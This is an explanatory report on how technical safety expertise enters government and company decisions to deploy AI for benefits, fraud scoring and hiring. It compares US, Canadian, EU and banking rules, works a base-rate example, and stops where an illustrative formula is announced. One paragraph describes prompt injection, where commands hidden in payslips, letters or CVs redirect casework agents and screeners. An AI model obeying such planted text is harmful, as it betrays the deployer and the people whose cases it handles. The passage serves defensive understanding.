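# Technical safety expertise in government and company decisions to use AI

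## What technical safety expertise adds to a decision about AI

Public bodies and companies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a job interview, a loan, a tax audit or a medical follow-up. The software ranges from a simple score to an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps by using tools or other software. Any such software is an everyday decision system if it makes or informs routine decisions about people or organisations. Its deployer is the public body or company that uses it, not the vendor or developer that built it. US federal policy classifies AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects.

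Technical safety expertise is working knowledge of how AI systems fail, how to test for failure, and how to limit and detect it in use. The manager who approves a fraud-scoring system knows its benefit and budget, and the lawyer knows what the deployer owes to claimants. Both can do their jobs without knowing why a system that is right 95% of the time can be wrong about most of the people it flags. But someone has to know this, and much depends on who that is and how early the deployer consults them.

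### Three everyday decision systems

Since May 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover the wait for their first payment. The model, built from past claims, gives each request a probability of fraud or error, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Requests above a threshold go to a caseworker, and payment pauses. The caseworker looks at the evidence without knowing whether the model made the referral, and pays or refuses. The outcome then goes back into the model. DWP is now testing another model to pick existing claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

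A CV screener does similar work for an employer. When several hundred people apply for one post, the software ranks them and a recruiter reads the CVs at the top of the list. The developer may have built the ranking from earlier hiring decisions, or may use a language model to compare each CV with the job description. Either way, the employer later finds out how applicants turned out only if it hired them.

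AI agents have begun to handle casework. Promise, a vendor, describes an agent that processes an application for help with energy bills in under two minutes, compared with five to ten for a trained reviewer. Staff then check the results. A more limited tool answers policy questions for caseworkers in the US food-aid programme SNAP and leaves eligibility to them, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026). StateScoop reported that the tool's makers plan to have it review eligibility documents too, so its role may change within a year of an agency approving it.

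### Where expertise can enter

An expert can help with six decisions: whether to use AI at all, what to buy, how to test it, when to launch it, how staff should use the output, and when to stop using it.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells departments to consider agents only where outcomes are clearly defined, decision boundaries are explicit, somebody is accountable, and the department can test, monitor and manage the risks throughout the system's life. The last condition is hard to judge without technical staff. Arkansas adopted an algorithm to set hours of home care for Medicaid patients without projecting how large the cuts would be. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued over the algorithm, said in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half nobody on the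 state's staff could explain how it worked mechanically.

The shortage of technical expertise is clearest when agencies buy AI. The US Government Accountability Office interviewed officials at five federal agencies for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), and officials at all five reported limited access to people such as data scientists and software engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to write the criteria for choosing a vendor. The disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract to meet a deadline, and that choice left it unable to require the vendor to test the product after the award.

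Testing before launch should include validation, which checks whether a system performs as claimed on the population and task for which the deployer will use it. Under US federal guidance, agencies' own test data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. Officials at the US standards institute NIST told GAO that there is no standard test. After testing, the deployer can launch the system gradually. Amanda Renteria of the non-profit Code for America told Axios that states should try a system in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility, which could mean that the system needs correcting.

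Once a system is live, the deployer has to decide how much staff should rely on it. The UK technology department (DSIT) wants agents to make no critical decisions "without human expert insight" (*AI Insights Integrated Agents*). Some agencies may not have enough staff for this. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts. Deciding to stop a project also takes judgement. In January 2023, the US Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking before it went into production, because officials found too little improvement over existing tools to justify the cost. GAO found that they recorded no lessons, although the department was buying several other systems for suicide prevention.

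### A worked example: 10,000 claims

Suppose a benefit office receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. That 1% is the base rate, the share of cases that have the property a system looks for. The office's AI system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only about 15% of the flagged claims are fraudulent (90 of 585), but a manager could easily take the 90% figure to mean that nine in ten are.

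Of the 100 fraudulent claims, the system flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 honest claims it flags 5%, which is 495. Caseworkers therefore receive 585 flagged claims, and 90 of them, about 15%, are fraudulent. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-flag rate *f*, the general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among the frauds. The same software gives very different results as the base rate moves:

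| Base rate | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Overall accuracy does not show the problem. At a base rate of 1%, the system classifies 9,495 of 10,000 claims correctly, or 95%, while software that never flagged anyone would classify 9,900 correctly, or 99%.

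The system may still be worth having, since caseworkers who picked 585 claims at random would expect to find about six frauds, not 90. That depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. If a caseworker just takes a quick look at the file, it may be good enough for 15% of flags to be correct. If the family's payments stop for a month, 495 honest households go without that money. A stricter threshold might catch 70 frauds and flag only 99 honest claims. That would raise the share of correct flags to 41%, but it would miss 30 frauds instead of 10. An expert can explain this trade-off, but the choice belongs to the official responsible for the service.

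An expert would next ask whether anyone knows the base rate, and often nobody does. DWP's top official, Schofield (2025), wrote in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the department has no random checks that measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent. The department estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 came to between zero and £60 million, out of about £800 million paid, or 0% to 7.5% by value. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister put fraud across all benefits at 2.2%, without stating whether that is a share of claims or of money.

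The performance figure for the advances model raises the same difficulty. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a control sample. It does not give the share of flags that are correct, which could be 3% or 30%. The control sample also needs explaining, because DWP combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the ratio could not exceed 2 except by chance, since half the control sample would have the same fraud rate as the flagged group. Presumably DWP drew the same fraction of each group. This is a small point, but a reader without statistical training would be unlikely to raise it.

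### What else an expert would ask

The 90% and the 5% came from a test on one set of claims, and performance can drop on a new population. GAO found that FEMA officials expected a model that assesses storm damage from aerial images to lose accuracy in regions unlike those in its training images, and that they had not documented what they told the vendor about the model's errors. The population can also change after launch. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI-driven surges in submissions to government. The paper does not cover fraud scores, but a model built on applications that people wrote themselves has not been tested on applications that a chatbot wrote for them.

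Developers can rarely train a model directly on the outcome the deployer cares about, such as whether a claim is fraudulent, so they use a measurable proxy. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refused payment. If staff sometimes refuse honest people who cannot produce a document in time, the model learns to flag similar people, and its measured accuracy goes up. Michigan's unemployment agency used a cruder proxy in the system it launched in 2013, which treated any discrepancy in the data as fraud. The state's Auditor General later reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraudulent and found that 93% involved no fraud, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A CV screener trained on past hiring decisions likewise predicts whom recruiters would choose rather than who would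 do the job well.

A model's error rates can differ between groups even when its average looks acceptable. In DWP's figures for 2024–25, the model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. It referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff upheld the referrals at about the same rate for both. This is fair by the standard that a flag should mean the same thing for each group, but unfair by the standard that people with legitimate requests should be equally likely to avoid extra checks, because non-UK nationals with such requests were more than twice as likely to face them. A model can produce such a gap without using nationality if it uses other details that correlate with it. DWP had too few responses to make the comparison for most protected characteristics,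 including race and disability. It decided to retrain the model and keep it running. The citizens' rights watchdog, IMA, looked into possible discrimination and closed the matter without further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

Deployers usually answer such worries by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision. That safeguard is weaker than it looks if the caseworker shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Researchers have reproduced this bias in experiments. The law professor Michele Gilman told Michigan Advance that human reviewers need to know the limits of AI systems to avoid deferring too much. DWP instead mixes high-risk requests with control cases and removes the score, so that staff have no score to defer to.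 This works for a fraud score but is of little use when an agent drafts the decision, because the caseworker has to read the draft.

The vendor of a product built on a language model may also replace the model, so that last year's test results describe software the deployer no longer uses. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) warns departments that there is "no 'final version' to validate against". The US General Services Administration runs the same tests on leading models over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify their higher prices.

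The other problem is that a language model can treat text as an instruction when it was only meant to read it. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants commands in material that the model will process. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models, and gives the example of a phishing email sent to an agent that monitors an inbox. A casework agent is exposed because it reads payslips and letters from strangers, and a CV screener because it reads documents written by people who want to be selected. The directorate advises organisations to deploy agents in steps and limit them to low-risk tasks.

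### Three routes into the decision

Training teaches people who already take part in a decision, such as buyers, managers and caseworkers, enough to ask for a base rate or distrust a flag, and it should change what they notice. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has teams consider whether a human in the loop has the expertise and information for the role, and what training that person needs. In the public record of its fraud score, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP entered "N/A" under required training. That fits a design in which caseworkers never learn that the model sent them the case, but it doesn't show what the managers who oversee the model need to know.

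Advisory and officer roles bring in people who already have technical safety knowledge. Each US federal agency has a Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for both promoting AI use and managing its risks. An advisory panel gives an opinion on a system but cannot stop it. These roles should change what decision-makers hear and when they hear it, since an adviser who arrives after a contract is signed can do little to change its terms.

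Review should affect whether an AI system goes ahead, and in what form. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for a demanding form of review, in which people with the competence, independence and influence to change the outcome examine the system critically. Before launch, staff may have to complete an impact assessment, a structured written account of the system's purpose, risks and safeguards. In peer review, qualified people who did not build the system examine it along with that assessment. After launch, the institution monitors and audits the system and lists it in an AI inventory, or register, of the systems it uses. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) covers audit committees' oversight of planning, deployment and scaling. Many regimes allow a waiver, a recorded decision that a system need not meet a required safeguard.

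### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a decision-maker would heed or ignore an adviser, but it cannot show how often either happens. Inquiries can obtain documents and witnesses and reconstruct who knew what, but because they begin with failures, they reveal little about places where the same arrangements worked. An experiment that assigns training at random can isolate its effect, though often among volunteers who face no consequences for a wrong answer. Measurements of live systems give error rates for real people, but seldom show whether an expert's involvement raised or lowered them. Audits and inventories establish whether an institution carried out a required step, but a completed form may still contain poor analysis. Interviews reveal obstacles that no form records, but they rely on people's accounts of their own work, and usually on small samples. GAO, for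 example, examined 13 acquisitions in depth and states that its findings from them cannot be generalised. Company records can show that a review office changed or blocked a product, but the company chooses which cases outsiders see.

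## What the written rules require

A rule that brings technical safety expertise into a decision has to specify who counts as an expert, at what stage they get involved, how independent they must be, whether their advice is binding, what the institution publishes, and who may waive the requirement. Governments and bank supervisors have settled these points very differently. Their rules are generally exact about deadlines, grades and paperwork, but vague about what the expert has to know.

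The rules also differ in which organizations they cover. The US memoranda and Canada's directive apply only to federal bodies. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies as well as public authorities, and the US guidance on model risk applies to banks. An American employer that uses AI to rank CVs for jobs in the United States falls outside all of them, although discrimination law and some state and city laws apply.

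### United States: an officer, a board and seven practices

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, sets US federal policy on the use of AI. Its main policy document is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (3 April 2025), a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-25-21. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies do not have to follow its risk practices.

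The memorandum gave every agency 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer. The agency's head may give the job to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person has "significant expertise in AI". The memorandum does not define this phrase, but it does set a minimum rank, which is senior executive or equivalent at the large agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers and grade 14 on the civil service scale elsewhere. The officer advises the agency's head, maintains the AI inventory, and sets up the processes for classifying, monitoring and independently reviewing high-impact systems.

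The large agencies also had 90 days to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary chairs it and the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair. Members must include people responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy and civil rights. The board consults outside experts as it sees fit. A statistician on the board might ask for a base rate, but the memorandum does not require any member to have tested a model.

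Neither the officer nor the board has to approve each system. OMB wants trained officials to accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose whoever is accountable for the system's intended results. In a benefits agency, that will often be the manager who runs the programme and asked for the software. This makes some sense, because the same manager answers for what goes wrong, but the decision then depends heavily on what the manager reads before signing.

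OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in many listed uses, including deciding on benefits, detecting fraud in government services, assessing patients' risk and screening applicants for federal jobs. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for each high-impact use, and must safely stop using any AI that does not comply.

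| Minimum practice | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Prepare tests and plans for reducing risk that reflect the results expected in real use |
| Impact assessment | Complete it before launch and update it over the system's life |
| Monitoring | Test and periodically review the live system, where feasible, for harm and for changes in the software, data or context |
| Operator training | Train, assess and oversee the people who act on the output |
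| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Remedies | Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and take their comments into account |

Under the first practice, an agency that cannot see a vendor's code, model or data must test another way, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor its evaluation data and getting the results. A technical adviser would be wary of the second method because the vendor could train on the test cases, and the agency would need new ones for the next round. OMB encourages agencies to check, where practicable, that vendors have not trained on the test data.

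Most of the expertise should appear in the impact assessment, which must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the data's quality and fitness for that purpose, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the timetable for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and points out concerns or gaps. These comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk and signs.

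The reviewer does not need any specified qualifications and cannot delay the launch. The independence test is also weaker than it sounds when an agency buys its software. Because the vendor developed the software, almost everyone in the agency counts as independent on a literal reading, including the team that chose the product.

Operator training covers the people who work with a system's output. It has to be periodic and specific to the system and how the agency uses it, so a general AI course is not enough. The official who accepts the risk should be "trained" as well, but OMB does not specify in what.

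A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, calls for agencies to form cross-functional teams, so that technical, legal and privacy staff join the contracting officer while the agency is still working out what it needs. M-25-21 also recommends that the agency use the contract to keep sufficient rights to its data, avoid dependence on one vendor, and provide for monitoring after the award. OMB phrases most of this as encouragement. FEMA, the disaster agency, could not make its vendor test a product after the award because the contract lacked such terms.

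### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The change roughly turned the Chief AI Officer from a risk manager into an advocate for AI, although M-24-10 already included "advocating within their agency and to the public" for AI's benefits among the officer's 21 listed duties. Seven of those duties concerned managing risk. The officer had to run a risk programme, carry out risk assessments where necessary, and set up controls to keep non-compliant AI out of use.

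Under M-25-21, agencies appoint an officer "to champion their agency's AI goals". The officer still oversees compliance and sets up the review process, but no longer has a stated duty to assess risks personally. OMB also dropped the requirement that AI, rather than data or IT in general, be a primary part of the job at large agencies, and lowered the minimum grade at smaller agencies from 15 to 14. The officer can still tell the agency's head that a project is not ready, but the text gives less support for doing so.

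Independent review changed more. In 2024 it was a separate minimum practice. The Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or an office already responsible for testing had to examine the impact assessment and the results of real-world tests to ensure that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The agency had to build this evaluation into its process for releasing software. In 2025 independent review became one component of the impact assessment. The reviewer reads the assessment and comments on it, but does not have to decide whether the system works.

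OMB made the training requirement less specific too. M-24-10 called for training operators to combat automation bias. M-25-21 still requires agencies to train people to interpret an AI system's output and manage its risks, but drops that example. An agency could still teach staff about automation bias, but someone there would have to know that it matters.

M-25-21 dropped several of the duties towards the public in M-24-10. Under M-24-10, agencies using AI that affected people's rights had to test whether it performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to notify people when it contributed to a decision against them. M-25-21 does not separately require either, although agencies must still look for possible violations of civil rights law. The 2024 text also called for a human review, with new testing, at least once a year. The review is now "periodic", at an interval the agency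 chooses.

*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" but did not change the legal definition. Under M-25-21, no system is too simple to count as AI, so the new term also covers a basic fraud score that learns from past claims.

### Canada: a score, then a published review

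Canadian federal departments have had to follow a directive on automated decisions since April 2020. It applies to software that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. The department first completes a questionnaire, and the score determines how much outside expertise it needs.

Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The project team answers them at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, when the answers should describe what the team actually built. The government advises departments to use a team with expertise in all the areas involved. Each answer carries points:

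| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Questions about data and impact account for 107 of the 169 risk points, and questions about the algorithm for only 15. The department then works out the final score as follows, where *R* is the risk score and *M* the mitigation score:

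- if *M* is below 80% of its maximum, the final score is *R*
- if *M* is 80% or more of its maximum, the final score is 0.85 × *R*

The impact level depends on the final score as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is level 1 (little or no impact), up to 50% is level 2 (moderate), up to 75% is level 3 (high), and anything above 75% is level 4 (very high).

Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at level 3. If the department has 61 of 77 mitigation points, it falls just short of the 80% needed to reduce the risk score. One more mitigation point would lower the risk score to 76.5, or 45%, and move the system to level 2. At level 3, the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision and the department's most senior official to approve the system. It required neither at level 2.

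Under the rules, a team that does not know the answer to a question selects the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for safeguards it cannot describe, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer. For example, a system whose true score is 50 points, or 30%, belongs at level 2. If the vendor has not explained where the training data came from, and the missing answers are worth 10 points, the score falls to 40, or 24%. That puts the system at level 1, where the department does not have to arrange a peer review, so the gap could go unnoticed by anyone outside the project.

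Peer review is compulsory from level 2 upwards. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets a minimum of one expert at levels 2 and 3. Level 4 requires at least two experts and at least two independent reports. The experts may come from another public body, a university, a civil society organisation or a private firm.

An expert needs at least five years of relevant work experience, or a combination of education and experience that the department accepts. That is the most concrete qualification in any of these rules, but it covers a broad range of work, including building models and researching how policies affect different social groups. A department should look for both technical and ethical knowledge, but at levels 2 and 3 it needs only one expert. A reviewer with five years in public policy might meet the experience requirement and be unable to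 tell whether a validation was sound. The government strongly recommends using several experts at every level, so that together they can judge both technical and ethical questions.

Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, including earlier work on the system, personal or institutional relationships, and payment for the review itself. If the department and the reviewer cannot resolve a conflict, that person must not do the review. The Government of Canada also recommends choosing experts from outside the department, and warns that two departments reviewing each other's systems could look biased. The department still chooses its own reviewer and may pay them.

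The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The review should start early enough for the team to fix problems, but late enough that there is a real system to examine. The reviewer first checks the questionnaire, and should stop there if the answers need correcting, since the impact level determines everything else. The rest of the review covers data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the model, and whether the system is ready for use. Reviewers should have access to the model where possible, but they need not reproduce its results. A reviewer who relies on the documents may spot a missing test, but is less likely to notice that the department ran a test badly.

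The final report separates minor issues from major ones, which often call for substantial changes before launch. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The report and the department's response go to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, who considers them before launch. In the United States, too, the expert's opinion goes to the official who runs the service.

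The important difference is that a Canadian department must publish the review on the government's open data portal before the system goes into production. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, it must publish a plain-language summary instead. It must also publish the final impact assessment. A department that launches a system over a major objection therefore does so publicly, whereas a US reviewer's comments may stay inside the agency. Canadian departments do not have to publish their response, however, so the public may see an objection without learning what the department did about it.

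The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes made systems more transparent, gave senior officials more responsibility, and strengthened testing and monitoring. Under the 2023 text, other duties increased with the impact level. Level 1 required no staff training, and level 2 required documentation on the system's design. Staff had to complete courses at level 3 and repeat them at level 4, where the department also had to verify completion. A level 4 system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government also had to keep the right to access and test proprietary software for audits and court cases, and the right to let outsiders examine it.

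### Standing panels in Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's federal government and the state of New South Wales each have an AI Review Committee, and the UK government has a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. All three bodies are advisory, so an agency can go ahead despite their objections. A Canadian department can also go ahead after a critical peer review.

One advantage of a standing panel over a reviewer the department recruits for a single project is that the project team does not choose the panel's members. Canada offers a similar option, in which a department can ask for a review by an advisory board that the Treasury Board Secretariat specifies instead of finding its own expert.

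### European Union: competence without a reviewer

The EU's AI Act requires deployers to have competent people overseeing an AI system once it is in use, but it has no equivalent of the Canadian peer reviewer. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a deployer broadly, as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, other than for personal purposes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026.

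Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to every deployer, whatever the system's risk. It originally required deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), employers should document their training and awareness programmes, but do not have to certify that each person is competent.

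The change is fairly small, since "to their best extent" was already a soft standard. Deployers must still consider what their staff know, where they will use the system, and whom they will use it on. A single online course for the whole workforce would fit that wording poorly.

High-risk systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, lending and public benefits, come under stricter rules. Article 14 is mainly about design. It requires the provider (the developer or the company that sells the system under its own name) to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

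The 2026 amendments did not change either article. Article 26(2) requires both competence and authority, so a caseworker who understands a fraud score but would get into trouble for disagreeing with it does not meet the requirement. The Act does not indicate how much competence is enough. The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems will now cover Article 26 and may clarify this.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before a high-risk system's first use. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The deployer must then notify the national supervisory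 authority. The article does not require an independent expert to check the assessment.

The 2026 changes make this assessment easier to complete. A deployer can refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the same information, and the Commission's AI Office will produce a questionnaire, including an automated version. These changes should save time, but they will also make it easier for someone who does not understand the system to answer every question.

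Another amendment could help technical staff directly. Testing a system for bias may require data about race, health or religion, which data protection law restricts. The new Article 4a lets deployers process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The deployer must control access to the data, must not share it with others, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a does not require deployers to run these tests. It also does not help a deployer that has too few responses to compare groups, which was DWP's problem with its fraud model.

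Most of this is not yet in effect. Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and has since been amended. Articles 14, 26 and 27 were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. At the end of 2026, Article 4 is therefore the only one of the four that binds deployers, and it requires them to make an effort rather than achieve a result.

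If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the new date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. A private employer that buys a CV screener before December 2027 and never has it redesigned might not have to comply.

### Banks: a reviewer who can change the outcome

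US bank supervisors described a more demanding kind of review long before the current rules on AI. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. The guidance is usually called SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number.

The central idea in the 2011 text was effective challenge. Reviewers needed the right incentives, which meant some separation from the people who built the model and had an interest in its approval. They also needed the technical knowledge to find the model's weaknesses and enough influence to get it changed. That influence could come from their authority, their standing in the bank, or support from senior managers.

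To validate a model, the bank examined whether the design and assumptions were sound, monitored the model in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. For a credit model, that comparison means finding out which borrowers failed to repay. A benefit office cannot easily do the same with a fraud score, because it rarely learns whether unchecked claims were fraudulent.

The guidance generally called for models to be validated by people who had not developed or used them and had no stake in whether they passed. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically. When validation uncovered serious deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model, or use it only under tight constraints, until it had fixed them. Banks were also supposed to review each model at least once a year. If a model came from a vendor, they were to ask for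 evidence of how the vendor had built and tested it. The guidance did not require banks to make any of this public.

This standard suits a credit score better than a chatbot. The 2011 text defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A borrower's probability of default is such an estimate, but a letter to a customer or a summary of a loan file is not, so generative AI fitted the definition awkwardly. If a bank used a language model to produce a risk rating, the output would be such an estimate, but the assumptions behind it would be much harder to examine.

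### The six points side by side

| | US agencies (M-25-21) | Canadian departments | EU deployers of high-risk systems | US banks (2011 guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is an expert** | Officer with "significant expertise"; no test for the reviewer | Five years' relevant work, or an equivalent the department accepts | Overseers with the necessary competence and training | People with the knowledge to challenge the model |
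| **When they enter** | Before launch | Shortly before launch | When the system is in use | Before use, then at least yearly |
| **Independence** | No part in development | Must disclose conflicts; should be from outside the department | Not required | No part in development or use, as a general rule |
| **Does their view bind?** | No | No, but the department should give reasons | Overseers must be able to override or stop the system | Serious deficiencies should stop or restrict use |
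| **What is public** | AI inventory; summaries of waivers | Impact assessment; review or summary | Public bodies' entries in an EU database | Nothing |
| **Who may waive** | Chief AI Officer | No waiver procedure in the 2023 text | Not the deployer | The bank, under its own policies |

Timing may be the most serious weakness. An expert is most useful when the deployer is still deciding whether to use AI, and few of these rules require one at that point. Canada comes closest with a questionnaire at the start of design, but the project team fills it in. Canadian departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage of a project, before they develop or buy anything, but the technical reviewer comes in when the system is nearly finished and the department has spent most of the money.

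The table also shows that the rules rarely call for the same person to have both competence and influence. A Canadian reviewer must have experience but cannot stop a launch, while the US official who accepts the risk can stop one but may know little about AI. The bank guidance called for both in its reviewers, and the AI Act calls for both in the people who oversee a high-risk system in use.

### Waivers and other ways out

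Within a US agency, only the Chief AI Officer can waive any of the seven minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must first show in a written assessment that following the practice would leave people's safety or rights less protected overall, or would unacceptably hinder essential agency work. The officer has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid, and the agency publishes a summary with its reasons. These conditions are almost the same as in 2024, but the official who grants the waiver now has the job of championing AI.

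It takes less paperwork to decide that a system is not high-impact in the first place. Under the 2024 memorandum, only the Chief AI Officer could exempt a system on the presumed list, and only after a documented risk assessment. An "appropriate agency official" can now do so by sending the Chief AI Officer a written explanation. The Chief AI Officer can overrule this decision, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

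Such decisions often depend on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for what the agency does. An agency could argue that its fraud score is not a principal basis because a caseworker looks at the evidence and decides. That argument is stronger the more often caseworkers disagree with the score, and would be weak if they accepted it 98% of the time. Someone has to study how staff behave to find out, and this technical question arises before the independent review begins.

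Pilot projects are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though OMB sets no maximum number of participants or months. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still follow the minimum practices where practicable. Canada's 2023 directive also excluded systems in test environments, but not those already making real decisions in production.

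M-25-21's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by humans. The memo might therefore not have applied to Michigan's unemployment system, which treated any discrepancy in the data as fraud, even if a federal agency had run it. Canada's directive explicitly covers rule-based systems.

In the EU, the provider first decides whether its system is high-risk. Even if the system's use is on the high-risk list, the provider can conclude that it poses no significant risk, document its reasons and register the system. The July 2026 amendments shortened the registration form. If the provider is right, its customers have no duty under Article 26 to appoint competent overseers. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so it should not apply to most CV screeners or to scores that rate individual claimants.

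## Why expert advice is followed or ignored

Under most of these rules, an official can read an expert's objection and launch the system anyway. A review changes the decision only if the reviewer is competent enough to spot the defect, independent enough to report it candidly and influential enough to get someone with authority to act. Bank supervisors look for the same three qualities in what they call "effective challenge".

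The fraud score in the worked example catches 90% of frauds, but only 15% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. A reviewer who lacks competence sees the 90% figure and approves the system. A reviewer who lacks independence works out the 15% figure but puts it in an appendix, because they need the project manager's goodwill for their next assignment. A reviewer who lacks influence puts it on the first page, and the manager acknowledges it but still launches on schedule. In all three cases, the agency has a completed review on file and the system flags 495 honest claims.

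Reviewers also need information, and Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, distinguish several reasons why they may not get it. A vendor may conceal details for commercial reasons, or the reviewer may not understand the technical material. Sometimes the project team never recorded why it made a choice, because nobody realised a reviewer would need to know. Training the reviewer helps only with the technical material. More paperwork won't solve every problem either, since a team can bury the important facts in it, deliberately or not.

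Advisers can influence a decision without having the power to veto it. Cobbe and colleagues describe accountability as a relationship in which someone gives an account to a forum, such as a court, an auditor or an elected body, that can question the account and impose consequences. A manager who expects to face such a forum has a reason to take an adviser's objection seriously. This is the argument for requiring Canadian departments to publish their peer reviews, even though the reviewer cannot stop a launch.

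### What a review is worth

A simple formula shows how these conditions combine. It is only an illustration, and the figures below are invented:

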